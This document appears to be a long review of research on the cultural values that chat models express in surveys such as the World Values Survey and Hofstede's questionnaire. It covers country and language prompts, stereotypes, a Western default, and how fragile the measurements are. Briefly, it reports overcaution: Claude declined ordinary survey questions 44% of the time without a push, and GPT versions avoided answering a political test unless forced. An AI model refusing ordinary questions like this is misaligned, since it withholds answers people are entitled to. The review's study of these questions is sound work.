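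If the second explanation is right, English would keep its advantage even if all translations were perfect. None of these studies can test this, but the explanation fits the finding that English helped most when models had to place countries relative to one another and had no average advantage when they had to reproduce a single country's profile.

A more practical reason is that some models follow instructions better in English. GPT-4 gave usable replies to 96% of country prompts in English but only 82% in the local languages. But models such as DeepSeek and Qwen answered nearly everything either way and still ranked the countries better with an English country prompt, so missing answers can't be the main cause.

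The 2023 results don't contradict this, because English itself was not the obstacle. ChatGPT did much better in the local languages than with the first English prompt, but it did almost as well in English when the prompt was reworded.

### When a country prompt produces a stereotype

Naming a country can lead a model to draw on the country's popular image instead of its people's answers. Gemini's Dutch organiser of bicycle tours and Llama's Russian who said "Comrade" are obvious examples. They are fairly harmless in a survey, because the researchers recorded only the number the model chose, and a model playing a caricature can still choose an accurate one.

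Stereotypes do more damage when they determine the models' answers. The WVS asks which qualities children should learn at home, and people can choose up to five from a list. Only 25% of Japanese respondents chose hard work, the lowest share in the 11 countries. The models chose it in 51% of cases when the question was in Japanese, 72% when the Japanese prompt also asked for a Japanese perspective, and 73% when an English prompt asked for one. Naming the country moved the answers further from those of Japanese respondents and closer to the image of Japan as a nation of hard workers. Averaged over the three kinds of prompt, the models chose hard work in 65% of cases for Japan and 21% for Germany, although more people chose it in Germany (40%) than in Japan.

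The opposite happens when a country's reputation agrees with the survey. The models' answers about religion followed the national differences closely, and GPT-4o's matched them almost perfectly when the prompt was in English and named the country. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen also did well on religion. The models did less well on trust in institutions, where a country's reputation is a poorer guide. When asked how someone from China would answer, GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

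A stereotype can therefore improve a correlation. If Chinese people score lower on indulgence than Americans, a model that greatly exaggerates the difference will still rank the two countries correctly. GPT-5 exaggerated it in English, with a gap of 117 points compared with 44 in the published scores. Asking in Chinese reduced the gap to 65.

Describing a person in more detail doesn't remove the stereotypes and may add others. When Asseri and Asseri gave JEV's respondents an age and a gender as well as a nationality, the difference between Saudis and Americans shrank. But the difference in masculinity between old and young respondents was larger than any difference between the two nations. Young Saudis scored 88 points higher on masculinity than old Saudis.

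## Which country's values do models give when none is named?

When a prompt names no country, most chat models answer value surveys more like people in north-western Europe and the English-speaking countries than like people elsewhere. When researchers compare dozens of countries, the United States is usually among the closest matches but seldom the closest. Chinese models lean much the same way as American ones.

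### "Closest to the United States" and "American"

When no country is named, a model's answers depend on whom the prompt asks about. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models to answer as "an average human being". An accurate reply would be close to the world average, so a reply that resembles one rich country misdescribes people as a whole. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, asked Anthropic's Claude to choose the option that best represented its own view, and no survey can show whether that reply is accurate.

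Researchers compare a model's answers with those of people in each country to see which country is closest. The result depends on which countries are included. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared 20 models with only Americans and Chinese people, and all 20 were closer to the Americans. Pourdavood compared Claude with 89 countries. Claude's answers correlated strongly with those of the United States (0.77), but 13 countries had higher correlations, led by Germany at 0.86.

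Both results could hold for the same model. To call a model American, a researcher would have to show that its answers fit Americans better than they fit Germans or New Zealanders, which is difficult because the countries are so similar. In Pourdavood's data, the confidence intervals for Germany (0.77 to 0.92) and the United States (0.63 to 0.86) overlap, so Germany's lead is uncertain.

### Five OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map

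Tao and colleagues used the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, whose axes measure secular-rational and self-expression values. They first tested three OpenAI models and later extended the study to five, the newest being GPT-4o from May 2024. They asked each question in English with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results. They tested GPT-3 with only one description, because OpenAI withdrew the model before the researchers had added the others.

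The researchers then named each of 107 countries and territories in turn and measured the distance on the map between the model's answers and the residents' answers.

| Model | Nearest countries by default | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer when named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | not listed | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, Norway, Denmark | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
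| GPT-4 | Australia, Iceland, New Zealand | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, Switzerland, Iceland | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

The United States is not among the three countries nearest in values to any of the four models whose nearest countries are listed. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, and the countries furthest from the models included Jordan, Libya, Tunisia and Ghana.

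Naming a country in the prompt brought answers closer to the values of most countries, and much closer for some. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan, for example, fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the average distance with these prompts was still 1.57, about the same as the distance between GPT-4o's default answers and Uruguay's values.

GPT-4o's default answers were only 0.20 away from those of Finns, but the distance grew to 2.43 when the prompt asked it to answer as a person born and living in Finland. For Switzerland, the distance grew from 0.45 to 2.48. The model's default answers were therefore close to those of Finns even though it had no accurate picture of Finnish people. Closeness on the map reflects only ten averages and doesn't show where the answers came from.

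### Does the fit decline with distance from the United States?

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used far more of the World Values Survey. They put its questions to an OpenAI GPT model 1,000 times each, kept 262 variables, and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they calculated the correlation between the model's average answers and those of the people surveyed there.

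They then compared the results with an existing index of cultural distance from the United States, which covered 49 of the nations. The greater a nation's distance, the worse the model's answers fitted. The correlation was −0.70, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in fit.

This is good evidence of a Western lean but weaker evidence of an American one. Atari and colleagues chose the United States as the reference point, and distance from New Zealand or the Netherlands might have worked just as well. The fit also correlated more strongly with the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85) and income per person (0.85) than with closeness to the United States. "Rich and highly developed" describes the best-fitting countries at least as well as "similar to America".

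When Atari and colleagues grouped nations by overall similarity, the model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* that the results hardly changed when the team later repeated the analysis with newer models and with a Spanish translation, but lists the closest countries as Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The general region is evidently a more dependable finding than the single closest country.

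Atari and colleagues also asked the model for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am ...". It mostly gave personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working, as people in Western countries tend to do. People in many other societies more often mention their family relations and social roles. A prompt about "an average person" can therefore produce answers typical of Western respondents even when it names no country.

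### GPT-5 and seven other models on the VSM

The same assumption shows up in answers to Hofstede's questionnaire. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave the questionnaire in English to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two versions of DeepSeek. The prompt described "an average person", either with no country named or from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. They collected 50 completed questionnaires for each of the 56 combinations of model and prompt, at the highest temperature setting.

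As in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown chose constants that centred the models' scores on 50, so the distances between models and countries are uncertain. Here 50 is the midpoint between the highest and lowest of the 56 scores on each dimension.

With these constants, the default answers of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and both DeepSeek models were closest to the United States. Mistral Large was closest to Japan, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. GPT-4 was further from the United States than from any of the other five countries, although Tao and colleagues had placed it near Australia and New Zealand. The two studies used different questions, but the arbitrary constants may well be part of the reason for this discrepancy.

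Comparing a model's scores only with one another removes the constants. The next table shows how far each model's default answers were from its answers for each country, in points per dimension. These figures are new calculations from Luther and Brown's published scores.

| Model | United States | France | Japan | China | India | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 19 | 60 | 53 | 44 | 50 |
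| Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 10 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 13 | 37 | 36 | 31 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 | 21 | 18 | 32 | 27 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 8 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 | 16 | 34 | 28 | 25 | 33 |
| Mistral Large | 13 | 10 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 26 | 18 | 24 | 23 | 25 |

When the prompt named no country, six of the eight models gave the average person values closest to an American's, while DeepSeek-V3 and the French model Mistral gave values closest to a French person's. GPT-4's answers no longer resemble an Iranian's. Adding "from the United States" to the prompt barely changed the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

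This is the clearest sign of an American default in any of these studies, but it concerns how the models portray Americans. If that portrayal is wrong, a model can treat everyone as American and still not answer as Americans do.

The models had trouble matching Japan and China. Averaged over the eight models, the distance to the published scores fell from 35 to 28 points per dimension for Japan and from 35 to 29 for China when the country was named. With the country named, the distance was 19 for the United States and 31 for France, the largest of all. Every model that answered as a French person was closer to the United States than to France.

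The differences between countries, which don't depend on the constants, show where the models went wrong. Japan's published masculinity score is 33 points above the American one, but only GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 put Japan higher. Four models put it lower and two showed no difference. On uncertainty avoidance, all eight models correctly put Japan above the United States, but seven wrongly put China above the United States too. Luther and Brown note that the models portrayed Chinese people as very proud of their country, which lowered China's score for long-term orientation.

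### Scores that crowd around the middle

A model with little information about how a country differs from others may give similar answers whichever country the prompt names. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when it gave five American and five Chinese models the VSM for 20 countries in 20 languages. The average scores for all the countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. Every prompt named a country, so the study did not measure the models' default answers, but it shows how they answer when naming a country has little effect.

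Sukiennik and colleagues mention the constant but don't give the values they used, and they say that they normalised the models' scores to a range from 0 to 100. A model that calls everything "very important" gets a 0 on dimensions made up of such questions before the constant is added, so the constant alone determines its score. Scores clustered in the middle can therefore result from uniform ratings rather than moderate values.

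Sukiennik and colleagues calculated a "deviation ratio" because a country with average scores would look well matched by accident. They divided the distance between a country's published scores and the 20-country average by the distance between the country's published scores and the models' scores. A higher ratio means a better match.

A model that gave the 20-country average for every country would get a ratio of exactly 1 each time, though the researchers don't mention this benchmark. The ratio for the United States was 1.99, so the models' error was about half what it would have been if they had repeated the average. The ratio was 1.13 for Germany, 1.03 for Japan, 1.02 for Spain and 0.87 for China. The models therefore did barely better than repeating the average for Japan and Spain, and worse for China. The unreported constants could change these ratios too, but the American lead is large.

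### Claude and the range of national averages

On divisive questions, some newer models give answers more extreme than the average of any country. Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4 55 WVS questions, chosen mainly because countries disagree about them, five times each. For 47 questions, he had enough valid answers to compare Claude with the averages of 90 countries. On 31 of these, Claude's answers fell outside the range of those averages.

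| Question and scale | Claude | Lowest to highest country average |
|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Do men make better political leaders? (4 is the strongest disagreement) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |
| Would you object to drug addicts as neighbours? (1 yes, 2 no) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 |

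Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds". This overstates the finding because it compares a single answer with averages. A country's average can reach 10 only if everyone in it answers 10, so anyone who picks the end of a scale is more extreme than nearly every national average. The question about drug addicts has only two answers, so the most tolerant country's average of 1.64 means that 64% of people there gave the same answer as Claude.

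Claude gave an unusual combination of answers. It chose the most tolerant answer about all eight groups of possible neighbours, and no country's average is that tolerant of every group. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, however, which combines many answers, its self-expression score of 1.88 was only just above Denmark's 1.87. Its secular-rational score was moderate and close to Germany's.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the instruction to choose a personal view. Without that instruction, Claude declined to answer 44% of the time instead of 15%, mostly on questions about religion and neighbours. But on the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.98. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet.

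*The Economist* put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models, and the blog Why Evolution Is True reproduces long excerpts from the results in *More biases of AI models* (2026). Like Claude, most of the models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner of the survey's cultural map with the Western democracies, and generally further into it than those countries. xAI's Grok scored as high on self-expression as the others but was much more traditional.

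### English in the training text

The most common explanation for the Western lean is that models learn from text that Western people wrote. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the web is in English. The best demonstration that training text matters is *The Economist*'s test of Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important and described the model as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain".

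Research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which *The Economist* also describes, supports the same conclusion. They put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English.

Sukiennik and colleagues found a strong correlation between how closely the models matched a country's values and how much web content exists in its main language. The evidence is weaker than this correlation suggests, because the United States is far ahead of every other country on both measures, and a single extreme case can produce a strong correlation. The researchers also counted all English content as American, although much of it comes from elsewhere.

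The amount of English can't be the whole explanation, or the United States and Britain would be the closest countries. Sweden, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands are repeatedly among the closest, although their languages make up much less of the web. People who write a lot online may be more secular and tolerant than their compatriots, so the values in their text would be closer to the average Swede's than to the average American's. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

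### Do Chinese models lean towards China?

When no country is named, models mostly don't give any particular country's values. Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire on moral values such as care, equality and loyalty. They repeated each survey 20 times per model and compared the pattern of answers with those of individual Americans and Chinese people, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1.

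On the World Values Survey (WVS) questions, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller among Chinese models than among American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country did not significantly affect the default answers. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese reduced the gap slightly more than having a Chinese developer did, but neither came close to removing it.

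The moral questionnaire results are hard to interpret because even the average Chinese respondent's answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' than to individual Chinese people's. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans considerably more than the Chinese average did. The WVS questions didn't have this problem.

The VSM studies gave consistent results. Both DeepSeek models described the average person as more like an American than a Chinese person, and the five Chinese models that Sukiennik and colleagues tested matched the United States more closely than the five American models did.

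In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. They asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The same four models had already rated, from −2 to 2, what agreeing with each statement would indicate on each of Hofstede's dimensions, and four people checked a sample of the ratings. The study doesn't use the VSM, so it needs no constant, but the researchers rescaled the scores to 0–100 to compare them with the published ones.

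The headline comparison includes only statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, which makes the two groups look further apart. The researchers also published the scores for all relevant statements. On those scores, when the American models answer in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, the two groups' averages differ by 0.12 points per dimension, compared with 0.44 between two models from the same country.

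The small differences between the American and Chinese models mostly run in the same direction as those between American and Chinese people. But of the two Chinese models, only Qwen fitted the Chinese profile well. DeepSeek's power distance score was even lower in Chinese than in English, although China's published score is high. With only two models per country, a difference between companies can easily look like a national one.

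A developer's country matters more on political subjects that its government cares about. In *The Economist*'s test, DeepSeek firmly denied that Taiwan is an independent country, while the Western models did not. The VSM and the WVS items that Haslett and colleagues used include hardly any questions of this kind, so a model can give the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and still give typically Western answers about divorce.

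Haslett and colleagues suggest that Chinese models have the lean because their developers use the same English text and training methods as American developers. Some Chinese developers may also train on the output of American models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this, but DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't check.

### Training on human feedback

Feedback training could push models further toward American values because developers reward answers that they or their raters consider helpful and harmless. Haslett and colleagues see signs of this in the moral questionnaire. The models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others and avoiding harm, which Chinese respondents rated only about average. These statements contributed more than any others to the similarity between the models and Americans.

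The obvious way to test the effect of feedback training is to give a model the same questions before and after it. Tao and colleagues come closest to this when they compare GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. GPT-3.5 was much more secular, and its average distance from the world's countries was 3.35, compared with 2.39 for GPT-3. But the two models also differed in other ways, and the version of GPT-3 in the study had already been trained to some extent on answers that people wrote or rated highly. GPT-4 also had feedback training, yet it was back near the world average on the secular axis. Feedback can apparently move a model in either direction, depending on what the developer rewards.

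Grok's answers support this. Its developer is American and presumably uses much of the same web text as its competitors, but Grok's answers were far more traditional than those of their models. The share of English on the web does not easily explain that difference.

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. One principle is to choose the "least discriminatory" response. Pourdavood argues that such principles push answers to the end of the scale, since the least discriminatory answer to a question about neighbours is to object to nobody. This explanation fits the results well, but both models he tested were trained this way, so he couldn't separate the effect of the principles from that of the training text.

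### Neutral answers with progressive exceptions

Alternatively, models may follow no country's values and simply tend to stay neutral on all but a few subjects. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that their ten models leaned towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, but they describe the models' answers as fairly neutral on most topics.

Claude's answers partly fit this description. Pourdavood writes that Claude took the most permissive position available on moral questions, apart from those about harm. But Claude gave homosexuality and sex before marriage a 10 out of 10, and prostitution and casual sex a 5. Haslett and colleagues also found that a few subjects contributed most to the models' resemblance to Americans on the WVS, above all homosexuality, corporal punishment and casual sex.

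A pattern like this would be enough to place a model near northern Europe. Neutral answers do little to favour one country over another, so the few strong answers largely decide the ranking. The countries most accepting of homosexuality and most opposed to hitting children then rank closest to the model, even if its answers on work, family and saving money don't match theirs.

Feedback training is the most likely cause of this habit, since developers have reasons to discourage both strong opinions and anything that sounds like prejudice. The habit also makes the choice of questions matter a great deal. Pourdavood picked the subjects on which countries differ most, which include many of those on which models take sides. A survey about thrift, promotion and job security would give a model far fewer chances to answer as Danes do.

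## Do the answers survive a change of wording, order or scale?

The answers often change with the wording, order or scale. A chat model can give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, but a different one when a researcher reverses the options or rewords the instructions. These changes can be as large as the differences between countries. Comparisons between models are more stable, at least for the models at either end of a ranking.

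### Asking again and asking differently

A model's answer is repeatable if the same prompt produces it again, and robust if an equivalent prompt also produces it. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested both properties by asking 12 models, in English, the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. They sent one version of each prompt ten times, then tried 30 versions that combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen".

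Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer all ten times on every question. But 25 of the 29 other versions of the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable produced a different answer from the first version. Most of these changes were small, since the answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale. Claude's perfect repeatability may be an overestimate, because Anthropic's interface doesn't let researchers vary the model's random choices in a controlled way.

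In the 2023 test, ChatGPT often gave different answers to two English wordings of the same question. Some of the disagreement may have been chance, because the test recorded only one answer per prompt.

Nguyen and Ahmad compared both kinds of variation with the differences between models. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers across repeats to the spread across wordings, then divided the sum by the spread of the models' average answers. This ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The count of 49 is probably too high, because adding two independent spreads overstates their combined size. It also depends on the choice of models, since the same noise gives a higher ratio when the models' average answers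 are closer together.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. The larger shift is about the average distance between GPT-4o's default answers and the world's countries in the study by Tao and colleagues. With the neutral tone, all ten models with enough answers to be placed on the map were in the self-expression half. The general lean towards self-expression is therefore much more certain than any model's exact position.

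### Reversed scales and rewritten cover letters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, ran a broader set of tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. For most tests, they set the temperature to 0 and averaged three runs, so chance had little effect on the results.

The researchers began with 180 four-point questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center, for which they had results from 15 countries. In one version of a question about religion, 1 meant "very important" and 4 "not at all important", while the other version reversed the numbers. They also asked for either the number of the answer or its full text.

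They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. One step on a four-point question equals 0.33 on the converted scale, so a model reaches an average shift of 0.114 if it moves about a third of its answers one step in the same direction. The benchmark is low because national averages lie close together, but a test of cultural alignment has to detect those small differences.

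The next experiment measured values indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with instructions to keep the content and length the same. This produced 100 pairs of letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Khan and colleagues then asked the models to rate the letters, and varied how they asked. The table shows how much each variation affected the ratings. A dagger marks statistically significant effects at the 5% level.

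| Dimension | Letters rated together or separately | Four, five or six possible answers | Role of hiring manager, career coach or applicant | With or without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046† | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069† | 0.293† | 0.178 |
| Masculinity | 0.076† | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283† |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102† | 0.043† | 0.338† | 0.298 |
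| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067† | 0.367† | 0.770† |
| Indulgence | 0.168† | 0.088† | 0.064 | 0.487† |

Fourteen of the 24 effects were significant. Scale length mattered most consistently, although its effects were small. The effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different formulas for two-way and three-way comparisons, and both formulas give more weight to conditions with more ratings.

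Two of the variations were less trivial than they seem. The hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", but the descriptions of the coach and the applicant didn't mention this focus. That phrase alone could favour letters with a long-term outlook, and the role had its largest effect on that dimension. The prompt that requested reasons told the model to give them before the rating, but the answer format below it listed the rating first, so it is unclear whether the models reasoned before rating or justified a rating they had already given.

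### From a few dimensions to a whole culture

Khan and colleagues tested whether a match on one or two dimensions shows that a model fits a culture generally, as researchers sometimes conclude. They divided 65 countries among the five models, which answered the VSM as a typical person from each country. They then used a computer program to group the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again by every smaller selection of dimensions. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the six-dimension grouping little better than chance. Agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, only when the selection contained most of the dimensions.

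The published scores of real countries showed much the same pattern, so the caution applies to Hofstede's dimensions as much as to chat models. He designed them to measure different things, and there is little reason to expect a country's masculinity score to predict its indulgence score. A model's success with Japan on uncertainty avoidance is therefore weak evidence of how well it portrays Japan on anything else.

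The researchers also checked whether country prompts brought the models' answers close to people's, using the 180 questions and 15 countries from the first experiment. They divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between nations. The ratio was 6.14 when the prompt asked for the perspective of a typical person from the country. It fell to 1.94 when a program searched for better instructions, using half of the questions and people's answers to them as examples. Even then, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from a nation's answers as another nation's were.

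A ratio above 1 can exaggerate the misfit, though, because national results average many people and so lie close together, while a model picks one option per question. A single Japanese respondent could also be further from the Japanese average than the German average is. The large difference between the two prompts is more informative, because it shows that much of the measured misfit depends on how the researcher asks.

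### Labels, midpoints and forced choices

The simplest reason answers change with the format is that models tend to choose certain labels. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave models questions from the American Community Survey and found that all of them were biased towards the answer labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over every order of the answers, models without assistant training chose almost evenly among the options, as if at random.

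The preferred label varies by model. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 1,000 questions in which one Llama model chose A 35% of the time and D 16%, while GPT-3.5 preferred C. Removing the letters greatly reduced the imbalance, which suggests that the label matters more than the position. If the scale is reversed between two versions of a question, a model biased towards the number 1 will call religion very important in one version and not at all important in the other.

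A related problem is that models can favour high or low numbers regardless of a question's content. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measured this bias with pairs of opposite statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A nervous person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both has a bias of one point above the midpoint and no measurable tendency to worry or stay calm. This bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between 56 models, compared with 9–16% of those between people. It was weaker in commercial models such as GPT-5.4 but still present.

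Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, so the percentages may not apply to national values. The VSM also has some protection, which they don't discuss, because its formulas subtract one answer from another and so cancel any pull that adds the same amount to every answer. WVS questions on whether something is justifiable have no such protection when researchers use them one by one, so a pull towards high numbers looks like tolerance. That pull can't explain every answer, though, because Claude gave homosexuality a 10 and the death penalty a 1 on the same scale in Pourdavood's study.

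Other models choose the middle of the scale when it has one. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar choices for every pair of 11 countries, in both orders. The model ranked the countries unequally when it had four possible answers and none was neutral, but it chose "no preference" every time when that was added as a fifth.

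GPT-4o may have learned to choose the safe answer whenever one is available, so the second result doesn't prove that it is impartial. But the ranking from the four-point scale describes only what the model does when it can't decline to choose. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of using the original study's statistical model, so they tested that study's general conclusion, not its exact figures.

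Forcing models to choose an answer was already a known problem by 2024. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave ten models the 62 statements of a popular political test that has no neutral answer. When the prompt didn't insist on a choice, three of the four GPT versions never picked one of the options and the fourth did so once. When the researchers insisted on a choice and tried ten nearly identical wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements and a Mistral model on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Both models still stayed in the same quarter of the political map throughout.

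### Evidence that larger models are consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found much more stability. Their paper, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They checked whether a model's answers stayed consistent when they paraphrased a question, translated it, or switched it between multiple-choice and open form, and whether its answers to related questions agreed. Large models such as GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 were fairly consistent in all four respects.

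The researchers also asked 165 people about controversial American topics, and their answers were no more consistent than those of the large models. Both people and chat models were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights. Most models with fewer than 34 billion parameters tended to choose answers in certain positions in the list, but the larger ones did not.

Moore and colleagues' results differ from those of Röttger and colleagues partly because the two studies asked different questions. Moore and colleagues included uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving, on which a model's answers are unlikely to change much, and mostly measured whether the model supported or opposed something. A model's answer can move from 7 to 10 on a WVS scale without changing sides, and that is enough to change which country the model resembles.

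### Scores that shift while rankings hold

*GYROval*, which appeared in September 2026, has the most detailed evidence on rankings. Didenko and colleagues wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. A model's choices place it on two axes related to the Inglehart-Welzel map, one from sacred to secular and the other from obedient to emancipative. Its score is the share of its choices that are secular or emancipative.

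The 20 models' average score depended heavily on their role in the scenario. It was 0.57 when they acted as a user's agent and 0.80 when they judged someone else's behaviour, a difference of 22% of the scale. The subject mattered almost as much, with averages from 0.55 for science to 0.76 for family life.

The researchers then ranked the models separately under each condition and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 1 divided by the number of conditions if they are random.

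| What changed | Conditions | Models | *W*, emancipative axis | *W*, secular axis | *W* expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Subject | 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 2 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Every figure is well above chance, but the agreement between roles is modest. On the secular axis, the rankings for two different roles had an average correlation of 0.35. However, each role had its own scenarios, and the researchers estimated that even perfectly stable models would have reached only 0.56.

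The ranking was most reliable at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while the Russian model T-Lite moved between 4th and 19th place on the emancipative axis. The role also affected some models more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2's emancipative score varied by 0.07 between roles, while that of GigaChat 2 Max, another Russian model, varied by 0.46.

The researchers used one prompt template and always presented the two actions in the same order, so these results provide little evidence about whether the answers would survive a change of wording or order. A computer could identify the secular or emancipative action from its wording in 141 scenarios, and that action was the second option in 129 of them. A model that preferred the second option would score high in every role, on every subject and in both languages, so a preference for one position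 could itself produce a stable ranking. The researchers report that a pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but the details of that test are missing from their records.

### A good match on average

The way a model generates its answer can matter as much as the question. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 WVS questions to four small models (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) in English, German and Czech. He asked for either a number alone or step-by-step reasons followed by a number. He also compared greedy decoding (equivalent to a temperature of 0) with the random sampling that chat services normally use.

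His first measure was the average squared difference from people's answers, after converting all scales to a 0-to-1 range. Between nations, it ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. When Mistral gave reasons, its difference from Americans was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. Depending on the decoding method, the same model was either much further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans, or about as close to them as another Western country is.

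Greedy decoding produced a larger difference than sampling in all eight comparisons with Americans. Reasons helped less reliably. With sampling, they brought three of the models closer to Americans but moved EuroLLM further away, from 0.059 to 0.125. The choice of measure also mattered, since a second common measure, which compares the whole distribution of answers, had a correlation of only 0.47 with the first.

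Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions correlated as people's answers do. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He treated each run of the questionnaire as one respondent, calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions, and measured how far the pattern was from that of each country. The distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between countries and about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and countries.

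Mistral's closest average match with Americans had a distance of 1.62 because its answers were too rigidly linked to one another. The rigidity may come partly from asking all of a run's questions in a single conversation, but asking each one separately would have left no individual respondents to compare.

### How to make a test more reliable

The first precaution is to change the order of the options. When a question has two options, researchers can ask it with the options in both orders. Shuffling a five-point scale would make it confusing, but they can run it in both directions and average the results, which cancels a preference for a particular number. Using only the reversed scale isn't enough, since Meyer and colleagues found the same bias with it.

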